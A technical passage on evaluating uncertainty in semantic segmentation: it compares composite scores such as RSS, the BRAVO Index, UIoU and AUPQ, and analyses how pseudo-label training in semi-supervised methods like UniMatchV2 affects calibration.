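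Two features of the experiment make its results harder to interpret. First, the pixels of known classes also come from Indian streets, so the networks are uncertain about some of them only because the road looks unusual, which lowers the AUROC. Second, guard rails and bridges occur in Cityscapes images, where they count as void, so the networks had processed such objects during training without a label for them. Of the four classes, the autorickshaw is the clearest case of an entirely new object.

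### Newer backbones

Many segmentation models now start from a foundation model, a large network pre-trained on a very broad collection of images. The 2023 study doesn't cover these, though later tests such as the BRAVO challenge of 2024 have continued to measure accuracy and confidence together. Landgraf and colleagues provide a small point of comparison, because their networks use DINOv2, a vision transformer of this kind. Here are the results for their larger supervised network, trained on half of the Cityscapes labels:

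| Images | mIoU | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 0.846 | 0.011 |
| Foggy Cityscapes, β = 0.02 | 0.728 | 0.040 |
| Rainy Cityscapes, Rainy₃ | 0.652 | 0.017 |

In rain the network lost 19 points of mIoU, nearly as many as ConvNeXt-B lost on ACDC, but its ECE rose by only 0.006, compared with 0.19 for ConvNeXt-B. This could mean that foundation models have largely fixed the problem that de Jorge and colleagues found, or it could equally be a product of the test. If the rainy set has only 33 scenes, a few missed buses and trains can lower mIoU but involve too few pixels to change ECE much, because ECE is averaged over pixels. Artificial rain and fog also leave out night and snow, which make up half of ACDC. Running the same network on ACDC and reporting ECE for each condition would separate these explanations. Until then, the synthetic results are weak evidence that a newer model's confidence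 can be trusted in real bad weather.

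## Combining the measures with a harmonic mean

When researchers compare two models on mIoU, ECE and several uncertainty scores, often neither model wins on everything. Landgraf and colleagues proposed merging four measures into one number, the Reliable Segmentation Score (RSS). It is a weighted harmonic mean:

RSS = (ω₁ + ω₂ + ω₃ + ω₄) / (ω₁/mIoU + ω₂/(1 − ECE) + ω₃/p(acc|cer) + ω₄/p(unc|inacc))

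ECE enters as 1 − ECE so that higher is better for every component. The paper's formula has ω₃ in both of the last two terms, but the text below it lists four weights, so this is almost certainly a misprint. It doesn't affect the results, because the last two weights are equal in both weightings the paper mentions.

With equal weights, which Landgraf and colleagues recommend, RSS is 4 divided by the sum of the reciprocals. Here are two of their models, a supervised one and the semi-supervised UniMatchV2. Both use one eighth of the Cityscapes labels and ViT-B, the larger of their two DINOv2 networks.

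| Component | Supervised | Reciprocal | UniMatchV2 | Reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mIoU | 0.829 | 1.206 | 0.840 | 1.190 |
| 1 − ECE | 0.982 | 1.018 | 0.978 | 1.022 |
| p(acc\|cer) | 0.942 | 1.062 | 0.873 | 1.145 |
| p(unc\|inacc) | 0.835 | 1.198 | 0.586 | 1.706 |
| Sum of reciprocals | | 4.484 | | 5.065 |
| RSS | 0.892 | | 0.790 | |

The ordinary averages are 0.897 and 0.819, a difference of 0.078, while the harmonic means differ by 0.102. The harmonic mean is never higher than the ordinary average, and it falls further below it the more the components differ.

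Because the reciprocals are added, the gap can be split by measure. The two sums differ by 0.581, and p(unc|inacc) accounts for 0.509 of that, or 88%. UniMatchV2's higher mIoU offsets only 3% of the difference.

### How strongly each component pulls

Let H be the equally weighted RSS and S the sum of the reciprocals, so H = 4/S. A small increase in a component x lowers S by 1/x² per unit, which gives

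dH/dx = (4/S²) · (1/x²) = H² / (4x²)

For UniMatchV2 in the table, this sensitivity is 0.45 for p(unc|inacc), 0.22 for mIoU, 0.20 for p(acc|cer) and 0.16 for 1 − ECE. Raising p(unc|inacc) by 0.01 therefore increases RSS nearly three times as much as raising 1 − ECE by 0.01. Halving the model's ECE from 0.022 to 0.011 would add only about 0.002 to its RSS, about as much as raising p(unc|inacc) from 0.586 to 0.590.

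A model can achieve a high RSS with poor calibration, although Landgraf and colleagues write that it must excel in all aspects. If the supervised model had an ECE of 0.2, about what de Jorge and colleagues found in real-world bad weather, its RSS would fall from 0.892 to 0.848, still well above UniMatchV2's. A low p(unc|inacc) limits the score much more. A model with a p(unc|inacc) of 0.586 and perfect values on every other measure would have an RSS of 0.850.

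A gain in the weakest component can also hide a large loss elsewhere. When the ViT-B version of UniMatchV2 was trained with half of the Cityscapes labels, its mIoU fell from 0.848 on the ordinary images to 0.698 in the strongest artificial rain. But p(unc|inacc) rose from 0.515 to 0.600, so RSS rose slightly, from 0.754 to 0.767. Anyone looking only at RSS would conclude that the model coped well with rain.

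RSS also changes a lot during training. Landgraf and colleagues plotted it for UniMatchV2 trained with one sixteenth of the Cityscapes labels. While mIoU climbed from below 0.65 to about 0.84, RSS moved between 0.76 and 0.91 without a clear trend. With an mIoU of 0.84, an RSS of 0.91 requires a p(unc|inacc) of at least 0.83, even if the other two components are perfect. The final model had a p(unc|inacc) of 0.586. The 0.15 range in RSS is larger than the gap of 0.102 in the example above, so when training stops could matter as much as the training method. The published tables give one value per model and no measure of spread.

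### Weights can reverse a ranking

Equal weighting gives accuracy a quarter of the weight and uncertainty quality half, although it is meant to avoid assumptions about priorities. Landgraf and colleagues mention an example of application-specific weights, with 1 for mIoU and 1/3 for each of the other components, which gives accuracy half of the total weight.

The choice matters for ViT-S, the smaller network, with one thirtieth of the labels:

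| | Supervised | UniMatchV2 |
|---|---|---|
| mIoU | 0.736 | 0.793 |
| 1 − ECE | 0.984 | 0.971 |
| p(acc\|cer) | 0.880 | 0.872 |
| p(unc\|inacc) | 0.663 | 0.606 |
| RSS, equal weights | 0.797 | 0.786 |
| RSS, weights 1, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.775 | 0.788 |

The ranking reverses once mIoU gets about 36% of the total weight, if the other three components share the rest equally. It also reverses if accuracy, calibration and uncertainty quality each get a third of the weight, with the two uncertainty scores splitting their third. UniMatchV2 then leads by 0.813 to 0.811. There is no obvious reason to prefer equal weights for the four components over equal weights for these three categories.

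The ranking in the earlier ViT-B example is much more robust, because UniMatchV2 would come out ahead only if mIoU had more than about 93% of the weight. Reporting this crossover weight with the score would show readers whether a ranking depends on a debatable choice of weights.

### The BRAVO Index

A harmonic mean of accuracy and confidence measures was already in use a year earlier. Vu, Valle and colleagues (2024), in *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024*, describe a contest in which teams submitted a label and one confidence value for every pixel. The BRAVO Index combines nine measures in two steps:

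Semantic = harmonic mean of mIoU, 1 − ECE, AUROC, 1 − FPR95, AUPR-Success and AUPR-Error

OOD = harmonic mean of AUROC, 1 − FPR95 and AUPRC for unknown objects

BRAVO Index = 2 · Semantic · OOD / (Semantic + OOD)

OOD (out-of-distribution) here refers to unknown objects, and its three measures test whether confidence is lower on those objects than elsewhere. In the Semantic part, AUPR-Success treats correct pixels as positives, while AUPR-Error treats wrong pixels as positives. FPR95 is the share of wrong pixels accepted when 95% of correct pixels are accepted.

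The organisers rank the pixels of all images in a subset together, so the index, unlike RSS, rewards lower confidence on a difficult image.

The test data consist of six subsets, the last four of which are altered Cityscapes validation images.

| Subset | Content | Used for |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | real fog, night, rain and snow | Semantic |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan | real scenes with unknown objects | OOD |
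| Synrain | 500 images with raindrops on the lens | Semantic |
| Synobjs | 656 images with inserted objects from 26 unknown classes | both |
| Synflare | 308 images with light flares | Semantic |
| Out-of-context | 329 images with random backgrounds for road and sidewalk | Semantic |

One track allowed training only on Cityscapes, while the other allowed any mix of seven listed datasets. Nearly 100 submissions came in. The winning entry in the Cityscapes track scored 77.9 out of 100. Kerssies, de Geus and Dubbelman (2024), in *First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge*, explain that they attached a single linear layer to DINOv2 and fine-tuned the whole network. The runner-up team scored 61.2 and the best baseline 47.1. (The winners give their margin as 10.1 points instead of 16.7, because their table includes another entry with 67.8.)

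The best entry with additional training datasets scored only 62.6. Vu and colleagues call this their most surprising finding, but the teams used different networks in the two tracks. A variant of PixOOD, a method for detecting unknown objects, allows a closer comparison because it appeared in both tracks. It scored 59.4 with Cityscapes alone and 60.8 with a second dataset added.

### The most accurate entry

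The entry with the highest mIoU used a Mask2Former decoder on ViT-g, the largest DINOv2 network. Kerssies and colleagues also submitted versions with a linear decoder. All values are percentages.

| | Mask2Former, ViT-g | Linear, ViT-g | Linear, ViT-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| mIoU | 78.2 | 77.6 | 75.9 |
| ECE | 5.0 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| AUROC | 87.9 | 92.3 | 92.3 |
| FPR95 | 63.6 | 37.6 | 37.8 |
| AUPR-Success | 99.2 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
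| AUPR-Error | 23.2 | 39.3 | 41.2 |
| Semantic | 49.7 | 70.0 | 70.8 |
| OOD | 92.1 | 83.4 | 84.8 |
| BRAVO Index | 64.5 | 76.1 | 77.2 |

Mask2Former's mIoU was only 0.6 points higher than that of the ViT-L entry, which used the same backbone, but 64% of its errors would have gone undetected, compared with 38% for the ViT-L entry. AUPR-Error accounts for about 61% of the difference between the reciprocals of their harmonic means, and FPR95 for 37%. ECE contributes very little, although Mask2Former's was three times as high.

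Yet the same confidence values identified unknown objects better than those of any other DINOv2 entry. With an ordinary average of Semantic and OOD, the Mask2Former entry would have scored 70.9, ahead of the smallest DINOv2 network with a linear decoder, which scored 69.9. With the harmonic mean, the Mask2Former entry scored 64.5 and ranked behind that network.

Across all submissions, Semantic and OOD were uncorrelated (R = −0.05). Scores on Synrain's altered images correlated with those on ACDC's four real-world conditions at between 0.64 and 0.88, while scores on SegmentMeIfYouCan had almost no correlation with those in fog, rain or snow.

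The results also suggest that newer backbones may be better calibrated in bad weather. The linear ViT-L network had an average ECE of 1.7% over the five Semantic subsets. If the average weights the subsets equally, the network's ECE on ACDC can't exceed 8.5%, whereas the four older networks discussed earlier had about 20%. DINOv2 may not be the reason, though, because a smaller network with conventional pre-training and an mIoU of only 44.9 also had an ECE of 1.7%. Kerssies and colleagues applied no calibration method and say they don't know why the values are so low.

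### Two problems with the Semantic score

AUPR-Error tends to rise with the error rate, which helped the runner-up team. Its best entry had an mIoU of only 43.2 but the highest AUPR-Error in the track, 58.5, and got a Semantic score of 58.7. Another of its entries had an mIoU of 69.3 but an AUPR-Error of 23.5, and got a Semantic score of 46.1.

The inaccurate entry ranked its errors somewhat better, with an AUROC of 84 against 76. But its lead on Semantic shrinks from about 14 points to 2 when I recompute that measure from the published averages without AUPR-Error.

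ECE causes a different problem. Poor calibration may be easy to fix, but the harmonic mean penalises it as heavily as a fault that would require a new network. An ensemble from McGill University had an AUROC of 92.5 and the lowest FPR95 in the track, 34.7, but an ECE of 52.7%. Since its mIoU was 73.9, most of its labels must have been correct, so nearly all of the gap between confidence and accuracy must be underconfidence. Raising its confidence values without changing their order would leave every other component unchanged. With an ECE of 5%, its Semantic score would rise by roughly nine points and become the best in the track.

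The UNCV workshop's *BRAVO Challenge* page announces a 2025 edition with the same six subsets and a new track for models trained only on synthetic images. The first round closed in June 2025. The page still lists the final round's deadline as undecided, and no results paper seems to have been published.

### Building uncertainty into the overlap score

RSS and the BRAVO Index compute each measure separately and then combine the results. Another approach is to let the model answer "invalid" at a pixel and to count that answer within IoU itself. *Guided Curriculum Model Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation* (2019) introduced uncertainty-aware IoU, or UIoU:

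UIoU = (TP + TI) / (TP + TI + FP + FN + FI)

True invalids (TI) are pixels of the class that the model marks invalid and that annotators couldn't identify from the image alone. The annotators later identified the true class of these pixels using a daytime photograph. False invalids (FI) are pixels of the class that the model marks invalid although annotators could identify them from the image alone.

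Suppose a class covers 100 pixels of a night scene. The model labels 70 of them correctly, misses 30 and wrongly gives the label to 10 other pixels, so its IoU is 70/110, or 0.64. It then marks 20 of the 100 pixels invalid, 15 that it had missed and 5 that it had right. If the 15 were too dark for the annotators and the 5 were visible, UIoU is 80/110, or 0.73. If all 20 were visible, it is 65/110, or 0.59, even though 15 of the warnings were justified. (The warnings do remove false positives from whichever classes the model had wrongly predicted there.)

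UIoU therefore increases mainly when the model is uncertain where people are uncertain too. If a model misses a clearly visible pedestrian but marks the region as uncertain, its UIoU improves little, whereas p(unc|inacc) would count the region in full.

The follow-up paper, *Map-Guided Curriculum Domain Adaptation and Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation for Semantic Nighttime Image Segmentation*, proves that UIoU exceeds IoU at a suitable threshold if the model is less confident on every invalid pixel than on every valid one and gets at least one invalid pixel wrong. On 151 night images from Zurich, each of four models had a best UIoU about 2 to 3 points above its IoU. The models ranked the same at every threshold, except that the top two, with mIoUs of 42.5 and 42.0, swapped places at high thresholds.

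For ACDC, Sakaridis and colleagues averaged UIoU over thresholds between 0 and 1 to avoid choosing a single threshold. But if a model labels a visible pixel correctly with a confidence of 0.8, that pixel counts as a false invalid at every threshold above 0.8, a fifth of the range. A constant confidence of 1 avoids this penalty, so a well-calibrated model can score lower than one that is always fully confident.

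### Uncertain objects

Panoptic segmentation also separates individual objects, such as two cars parked next to each other. Its usual score is panoptic quality. A predicted segment matches a true one if their IoU is above 0.5, and panoptic quality is the summed IoU of the matches divided by TP + FP/2 + FN/2, where TP, FP and FN count segments.

*MUSES* (Brödermann et al., 2024) extended this score to uncertainty. Its dataset contains 2,500 annotated driving scenes, most at night or in bad weather. Annotators labelled each image in two stages, as for ACDC, but also used lidar and other sensors in the second. A pixel counts as difficult if its class changed or remained unknown, or if only the division into objects was unclear. If the model is uncertain about a difficult pixel, the pixel becomes a wildcard that can match the correct segment. If the model is uncertain about an easy pixel, the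 pixel counts as wrong. The final score, AUPQ, is an average over 256 pairs of thresholds, each with one threshold for the class and one for the object.

| Confidence used with the same Mask2Former predictions | AUPQ |
|---|---|
| 100% everywhere | 46.9 |
| The model's own confidence | 44.3 |
| The true difficulty map | 75.2 |

The model scored worse with its own confidence than with no warnings. Brödermann and colleagues conclude that this confidence is not well calibrated to the difficulty labels. Averaging over thresholds probably contributed, since it penalises moderate confidence on easy pixels, as it does in ACDC. They also point out that the comparison makes sense only for camera-based models, because a model with lidar may have good reason to be confident where the picture is too dark.

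The four scores differ in where they expect a model to be uncertain, and in what annotation they need:

| Score | Where uncertainty should be high | Annotation needed |
|---|---|---|
| RSS | where the label is wrong | ordinary masks |
| BRAVO Index | where the label is wrong, and on unknown objects | masks that also mark unknown objects |
| Average UIoU | where people can't identify the class | a second mask of invalid regions |
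| AUPQ | where people can't identify the class or separate the objects | a map of difficult pixels |

### Is a single number worth having?

The best argument for a composite score is practical. Researchers try to improve the measure that benchmarks rank by, which is currently usually mIoU. A leaderboard has to order its entries, and a harmonic mean makes it hard for an entry that neglects one measure to win. In the BRAVO challenge, an entry built on SegFormer had a Semantic score of 66.3, higher than the runner-up team's, but an OOD score of 22.5. Its index of 33.6 was the lowest in the track, below all three baselines. That ranking seems right because the contest was partly about unknown objects.

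One objection is that the components overlap. With a median threshold, the error rate and p(unc|inacc) together determine p(acc|cer), so RSS rewards the same improvement twice. The published values for UniMatchV2 in the first example imply an error rate of 15%, which looks too high for an mIoU of 0.84. At that rate, raising p(unc|inacc) by 0.1 would add 0.041 to RSS directly and another 0.007 through p(acc|cer), so the double counting is modest. It is a bigger issue in the BRAVO Index, where four of the six Semantic measures come from a single ranking of pixels by confidence. Changing the weights could correct for this in either score.

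The scales are a more serious problem, because a harmonic mean treats 0.5 as equally bad on every component. A p(unc|inacc) of 0.5 at the median means the uncertainty is useless. An mIoU of 0.5 is poor but far from useless, and an ECE of 0.5 would be extremely poor. Rescaling p(unc|inacc) to 2q − 1, where q is the original value, would give useless uncertainty a score of zero, as in PRR. The two RSS values in the first example would then be 0.837 and 0.436 instead of 0.892 and 0.790. Replacing 1 − ECE with 1 − 10 · ECE would make halving UniMatchV2's ECE worth 0.023 instead of 0.002. Neither rescaling is more correct than the original, but the choice of scale greatly changes how good the same models appear.

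Rankings avoid this problem. *How to Judge a Competition*, a chapter on evaluating contest entries, lists average rank and pairwise comparisons among the ways to combine scores, and neither depends on the scale of a component. But ranks ignore the size of a difference. In the ViT-S example, the supervised model scores better on three of the four components, and its lead of 0.008 in p(acc|cer) counts as much as UniMatchV2's lead of 0.057 in mIoU.

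A composite can also favour the wrong model for a particular use. Suppose a system acts on the more certain half of each image and leaves the rest to a fallback. Models X and Y both have an ECE of 0.02.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| mIoU | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Wrong pixels per 1,000 | 30 | 80 |
| Share of wrong pixels in the uncertain half | 70% | 85% |
| Wrong pixels in the certain half | 9 | 12 |
| RSS | 0.861 | 0.878 |

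X makes fewer mistakes than Y, both overall and among the pixels the system acts on, but Y has the higher RSS because it makes many more errors that are easy to flag.

Like RSS, mIoU doesn't measure the consequences of a decision, but it has a direct meaning in terms of pixels. The F1 score, the best-known harmonic mean in machine learning, does too. It combines precision and recall, which are both fractions with TP as the numerator, so their harmonic mean simplifies to a single fraction, the Dice score. The components of RSS have no common numerator, and an RSS of 0.79 isn't a share of anything.

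For a decision, it is more useful to set an acceptable level of error and ask what a model can do within it. Conformal risk control uses labelled images to choose a setting that keeps the expected error below that level, but the guarantee holds only if new images resemble the labelled ones. *Model-Agnostic Uncertainty-Aware Semantic Segmentation with Conformal Risk Guarantees for Scene Understanding* (2026) reports that a change of dataset weakened both this control and the filtering of predictions by uncertainty, and recommends continuous monitoring and recalibration.

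## How semi-supervised training changes confidence

In the last section's examples, UniMatchV2 was more accurate than a supervised network with the same backbone and annotated images, but its entropy flagged fewer of its errors. The main difference is that UniMatchV2 also trains on its own predictions. Some of those predictions are wrong, and the training loss treats them the same as the correct ones.

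### One training step

Most recent methods use weak-to-strong consistency, a scheme made popular by FixMatch, a method for image classification. Every training step uses some annotated images, on which the network minimises ordinary cross-entropy, and some unannotated ones. Each unannotated image goes through five stages:

1. Random resizing, cropping and mirroring produce a lightly altered copy.
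2. A teacher network predicts class probabilities for this copy. The most probable class at each pixel becomes the pseudo-label.
3. A threshold, usually 0.95, removes every pixel with a lower confidence from the loss.
4. Colour changes, blurring and CutMix turn the light copy into a strongly altered one. CutMix pastes in a rectangle from another image, along with that image's pseudo-labels.
5. The network in training, called the student, learns to predict the remaining pseudo-labels on the strongly altered copy.

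For an image with N pixels, the loss is

L = (1/N) Σ 1[c ≥ τ] · (−log p_ŷ)

Here c is the teacher's confidence at a pixel, τ is the threshold and ŷ is the pseudo-label. The bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The last term contains the student's probability for class ŷ on the altered copy.

The teacher gets the easier copy because its labels are more accurate there. The student gets the harder one because it would learn little from an image on which it already agrees with the label. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Consistency in Semi-Supervised Semantic Segmentation*, measured how much this matters on Pascal VOC with a ResNet-101. These are the mIoU values in per cent:

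| Annotated images | 92 | 183 | 366 | 732 | 1,464 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pseudo-labels | 45.1 | 55.3 | 64.8 | 69.7 | 73.5 |
| Pseudo-labels, no strong alteration | 39.5 | 52.7 | 65.5 | 69.2 | 74.6 |
| Pseudo-labels with CutMix | 56.7 | 67.9 | 71.9 | 75.1 | 78.3 |
| Pseudo-labels with CutMix and colour changes | 63.9 | 73.0 | 75.5 | 77.8 | 79.2 |

With 92 annotated images and no strong alteration, pseudo-labels made the network worse than if it had ignored the other images altogether.

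### UniMatchV1 and UniMatchV2

UniMatchV1 is the method of that 2022 paper. Yang, Zhao and Zhao (2024), in *UniMatch V2*, revised it for newer backbones.

| | UniMatchV1 | UniMatchV2 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual network | ResNet with a DeepLabv3+ decoder | DINOv2 with a DPT decoder |
| What the student learns from | two strongly altered copies, plus the light copy with feature dropout | two strongly altered copies, both with feature dropout |
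| Teacher | the student itself | a moving average of the student |
| Threshold | 0.95, but 0 on Cityscapes | 0.95 on every dataset |

Feature dropout acts inside the network. The backbone turns an image into a stack of feature maps, called channels, from which the decoder predicts the classes. Dropout sets a random half of the channels to zero, so the decoder must predict the classes from the rest. UniMatchV1 applies dropout only to the light copy, because combining it with strong image changes made the task too hard for a ResNet.

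With DINOv2, that separate dropout copy contributed very little. Even with the older backbone, its loss was several times smaller than the loss from the altered images. Removing the copy improved results in four of five settings on ADE20K. UniMatchV2 therefore applies dropout to the strongly altered copies. One keeps a random half of the channels and the other keeps the remaining half. Both double what they keep to preserve the overall scale.

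After each step, UniMatchV2 updates the teacher's weights θₜ from the student's weights θₛ:

θₜ ← γθₜ + (1 − γ)θₛ

The factor γ rises to 0.996 early in training. At that value, a given version of the student loses half its influence on the teacher after about 170 steps.

The two versions of UniMatch use different confidence thresholds on Cityscapes. UniMatchV1 uses a threshold of 0, so it trains on every pseudo-label, however low its confidence. A difference in calibration between the two versions on Cityscapes could therefore come from the threshold, the teacher, the dropout or the backbone.

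The backbone has the largest effect on accuracy. With 183 annotated Pascal images, UniMatchV1 raised the mIoU of a ResNet-101 from 55.3% to 77.2%, and UniMatchV2 raised the mIoU of DINOv2-B, a ViT-B model, from 82.1% to 87.9%. DINOv2-B without pseudo-labels was therefore more accurate than the ResNet-101 trained with UniMatchV1.

### The gradient of a hard pseudo-label

A hard pseudo-label names one class and discards the teacher's probabilities. Write k for that class. The student's loss at the pixel is

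L = −log pₖ = −zₖ + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

and its derivatives with respect to the logits are

∂L/∂zₖ = pₖ − 1

∂L/∂zⱼ = pⱼ for every other class j

Gradient descent with step size η raises the logit of class k by η(1 − pₖ) and lowers the logit of every other class j by ηpⱼ, so pₖ must increase whether or not k is the true class.

For example, suppose the teacher labels two pixels as road with a confidence above 0.95. The first is road and the second is sidewalk. On the strongly altered copy, the student's logits at both are 2, 1 and 0 for road, sidewalk and person. A step of size 1, applied directly to the logits, changes both pixels in the same way:

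| | Road | Sidewalk | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Derivative of the loss | −0.33 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Probability after | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

Measured against the true class, the log loss of the first pixel falls from 0.41 to 0.26, while that of the second rises from 1.41 to 1.84. An annotator's label would have changed the second pixel's probabilities to 0.36 for road and 0.55 for sidewalk, correcting the mistake in a single step. (Real training changes weights that all pixels share, so the other pixels in a batch can outweigh this one and move its probabilities the other way.)

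The derivatives reach zero only when pₖ is 1. Li and Qin (2026), in *Are We Overconfident in Models and Results for Semi-Supervised 3D Medical Image*, use this to argue that training on hard pseudo-labels ends in complete confidence even where the label is wrong, so confidence can no longer be used to detect the error. But annotators' labels are also hard, and supervised training also pushes confidence towards 1, so the argument is incomplete without a difference between the two kinds of training.

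### Why errors can sustain themselves

The difference shows up in groups of similar pixels. Take pixels that look identical to the network, of which 70% are road and 30% are sidewalk. If a share r of their training labels is road, the average loss is

−r log p − (1 − r) log(1 − p)

where p is the predicted probability of road. The loss is lowest at p = r. With annotators' labels, r is 0.70, so training leads to a calibrated confidence. A teacher that gives all these pixels the same prediction labels every one of them road, which makes r equal to 1. If annotated and pseudo-labelled pixels have equal weight, the best p is the average of 0.70 and 1, or 0.85. The network is then overconfident by 15 points.

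A threshold of 0.95 prevents this as long as the teacher is calibrated, because its confidence on the group is 0.70 and the pixels never enter the loss. But the threshold works less well for a group that has once passed it. Let a be the accuracy on the group and w the weight of its pseudo-labels relative to all its labels. Training then leads to a confidence of (1 − w)a + w, and the group stays above the threshold if

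a ≥ (0.95 − w) / (1 − w)

With equal weights, any group of pixels with an accuracy of at least 90% can stay above the threshold once it gets there. If the annotated images contain few pixels from the group and w is 0.9, an accuracy of 50% is enough. If they contain none, any accuracy is enough. This simple model assumes that training reaches the lowest possible loss and that teacher and student see the same image, but it suggests looking for confident errors on objects and surfaces that are rare in the annotated images.

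Researchers call this self-reinforcement confirmation bias. In *DualFete*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for it in segmentation of the heart's left atrium, using 16 annotated scans and a number of unannotated ones. They followed one unannotated scan over the last 100 training steps. On that scan, the usual teacher-student methods repeated the same mistakes, often with low entropy, and pseudo-label accuracy hardly changed. This fits the argument above, although one scan can't show how common the problem is.

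One remedy is soft pseudo-labels, which keep the teacher's probabilities q. The derivative becomes pⱼ − qⱼ, so training pushes the student's confidence towards the teacher's instead of towards 1. According to Yi and colleagues, Arazo and colleagues used soft labels against confirmation bias in 2020, along with a minimum share of annotated data in every batch. The minimum share limits w in the formula above. Yi and colleagues' own method takes a trial step on the pseudo-labels and checks whether the loss on annotated images falls. If it rises, the teacher lowers the probability of those pseudo-labels. Unlike a confidence threshold, this check uses some information about the true classes.

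### What can improve calibration

Pseudo-labels can also make a network better calibrated. When UniMatchV2 trains with 183 annotated Pascal images, it also uses about 10,400 unannotated ones. A network trained only on the 183 annotated images can fit them almost perfectly and remain highly confident on new images, where it is less accurate. Suppose its average confidence on new images is 0.97 and its accuracy is 0.90. If pseudo-labels raise the accuracy to 0.94 without changing the confidence, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 0.07 to 0.03.

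Strong alteration can also help by teaching the student to be less confident when the picture contains less information. The teacher may separate road from sidewalk by colour, while the student is given a grey copy where they look the same. If 80% of those lookalike pixels have the pseudo-label road and 20% have sidewalk, the student's loss is lowest when it predicts road with a confidence of 0.80. This effect may or may not carry over from grey and blurred images to fog or darkness.

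An averaged teacher protects against brief mistakes much better than lasting ones, because a few bad steps barely change its weights. Li and Qin point out that a teacher made from the student tends to make the same predictions as the student, so agreement between them is weak evidence that a label is correct. Better backbones reduce the number of wrong pseudo-labels.

On Cityscapes, both versions of UniMatch also use online hard example mining, which concentrates the loss for annotated images on the pixels with the worst predictions. This probably lowers confidence, since easy pixels no longer push it up. Papers on pseudo-labels mostly report only mIoU or Dice, so there is little direct evidence of how large these effects are.

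### When almost every pixel is confident

*CW-BASS v2* (Tarubinga, 2026), a single-author preprint from August, measures how confident DINOv2 teachers are. On Pascal VOC with 183 annotated images, a DINOv2 teacher had a confidence of at least 0.95 on 98% of the validation pixels, compared with 53% for a ResNet-50 teacher. Tarubinga calls this concentration of confidence near 1 "saturation".

The DINOv2 teacher nevertheless had the lower ECE, 0.007 against the ResNet's 0.024, because nearly all its confident predictions were right. But Tarubinga warns against relying on this comparison because the ResNet was only partly trained. Also, no DINOv2 network was trained without pseudo-labels, so these values don't show whether the pseudo-labels raised or lowered the ECE.

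At confidences below 0.95, the DINOv2 teacher was clearly overconfident, while the ResNet's confidence roughly matched its accuracy. Only 2% of the pixels were in that range, so even a gap of 0.2 between confidence and accuracy there would add just 0.004 to the ECE.

The same recipe gave very different results on other datasets. For each finished teacher, the table shows how many pixels had a confidence of at least 0.95 and how many of those were correct. The last column is the mIoU with an adaptive threshold minus the mIoU with a fixed threshold of 0.95.

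| Dataset and DINOv2 size | Confident pixels | Correct among them | Adaptive minus fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC, base | 97.8% | 98.5% | −5.08 |
| Pascal VOC, small | 96.7% | 98.4% | −4.52 |
| Cityscapes, base | 92.4% | 98.4% | −0.49 |
| Cityscapes, small | 92.0% | 98.1% | −0.35 |
| ADE20K, base | 85.0% | 89.3% | +1.48 |
| ADE20K, small | 82.1% | 89.2% | +0.67 |

On ADE20K, which has 150 classes, about one confident pixel in nine was wrong. For the base model, 85% of pixels had a mean confidence of at least 0.95 but an accuracy of 89.3%, so they alone contribute at least 0.85 × 0.057, or 0.048, to the ECE. That is about seven times the whole ECE on Pascal VOC. A low ECE on Pascal VOC therefore does not guarantee a low ECE on a harder dataset, even with the same backbone and training method.

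The problem did not show up on the annotated training images, where 98.4% of the ADE20K teacher's confident pixels were correct, almost the same share as for the Pascal teacher on new images. The network had fitted those training images, so it made unusually few errors on them. Checking pseudo-labels on such images will therefore overestimate their quality.

### Should the threshold adapt?

Adaptive thresholds lower the cutoff for some classes or stages of training to keep correct pseudo-labels that a fixed threshold would discard. Tarubinga compared five adaptive thresholds with a fixed threshold of 0.95 on Pascal VOC, using three random seeds for each. The fixed threshold had a mean mIoU of 86.2%, while the adaptive ones ranged from 79.4% to 84.4%. The difference was statistically significant for only two of the five, and the fixed-threshold runs also used a different loss on the unannotated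 images, which may explain part of the difference.

The best adaptive rule, taken from an earlier version of CW-BASS, sets its cutoff from the teacher's average confidence. With its original constants, the cutoff can never exceed 0.34, so it let in 99.9% of the teacher's errors, compared with 63% for the fixed threshold of 0.95. The published numbers for Pascal suggest that roughly 40% of the pixels that only the lower cutoff admits are labeled wrong, although Tarubinga describes these pixels as almost pure noise. Wrong pixels above 0.95 make up about 1.5% of all pixels. If those are 63% of the errors, the total error rate is about 2.3%, which leaves 0.9% for the band below 0.95, and that band contains 2.2% of all pixels. The exact share is uncertain because the two measurements used different numbers of images, but a 40% error rate would be reason enough to leave these pixels out.

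The 63% figure also shows how little a fixed threshold filters out late in training. By the end, the threshold kept 98.9% of pixels. Most of the teacher's remaining errors were above it, and the student learned them as if they were correct.

CW-BASS v2 keeps the fixed threshold if at least 95% of the confident pixels are correct on held-out images, and otherwise uses an adaptive one. This rule picks the better threshold for all six teachers in the table, but so would any cutoff between 89.3% and 98.1%. The six teachers also come from only three datasets, and the gains on ADE20K are based on one seed each. The evidence is stronger for measuring the accuracy of confident pixels on held-out images than for the 95% cutoff.

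### Looking beyond the highest probability

If correct and wrong pixels both have a confidence near 1, another signal might separate them. In *When Confidence Fails*, Liu and Liu (2025) also use the way the remaining probability is distributed among the other classes. They trust a prediction more if that probability is spread evenly than if most of it belongs to one class.

Two pixels with probabilities of (0.96, 0.02, 0.02) and (0.96, 0.04, 0) have the same confidence, but this rule ranks the first higher because the second's remaining probability all falls on one class. Entropy is 0.20 for the first pixel and 0.17 for the second, so an entropy threshold would treat the first as more uncertain.

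The mathematical case for the new signal is weak. Liu and Liu start from an ideal prediction in which all the other classes have the same tiny probability, so they assume the preference for an even spread from the start. They also argue that the signal matters more as confidence approaches 1, because its coefficient grows. But the differences between the remaining probabilities shrink at the same time, and the product of the coefficient and these differences stays bounded.

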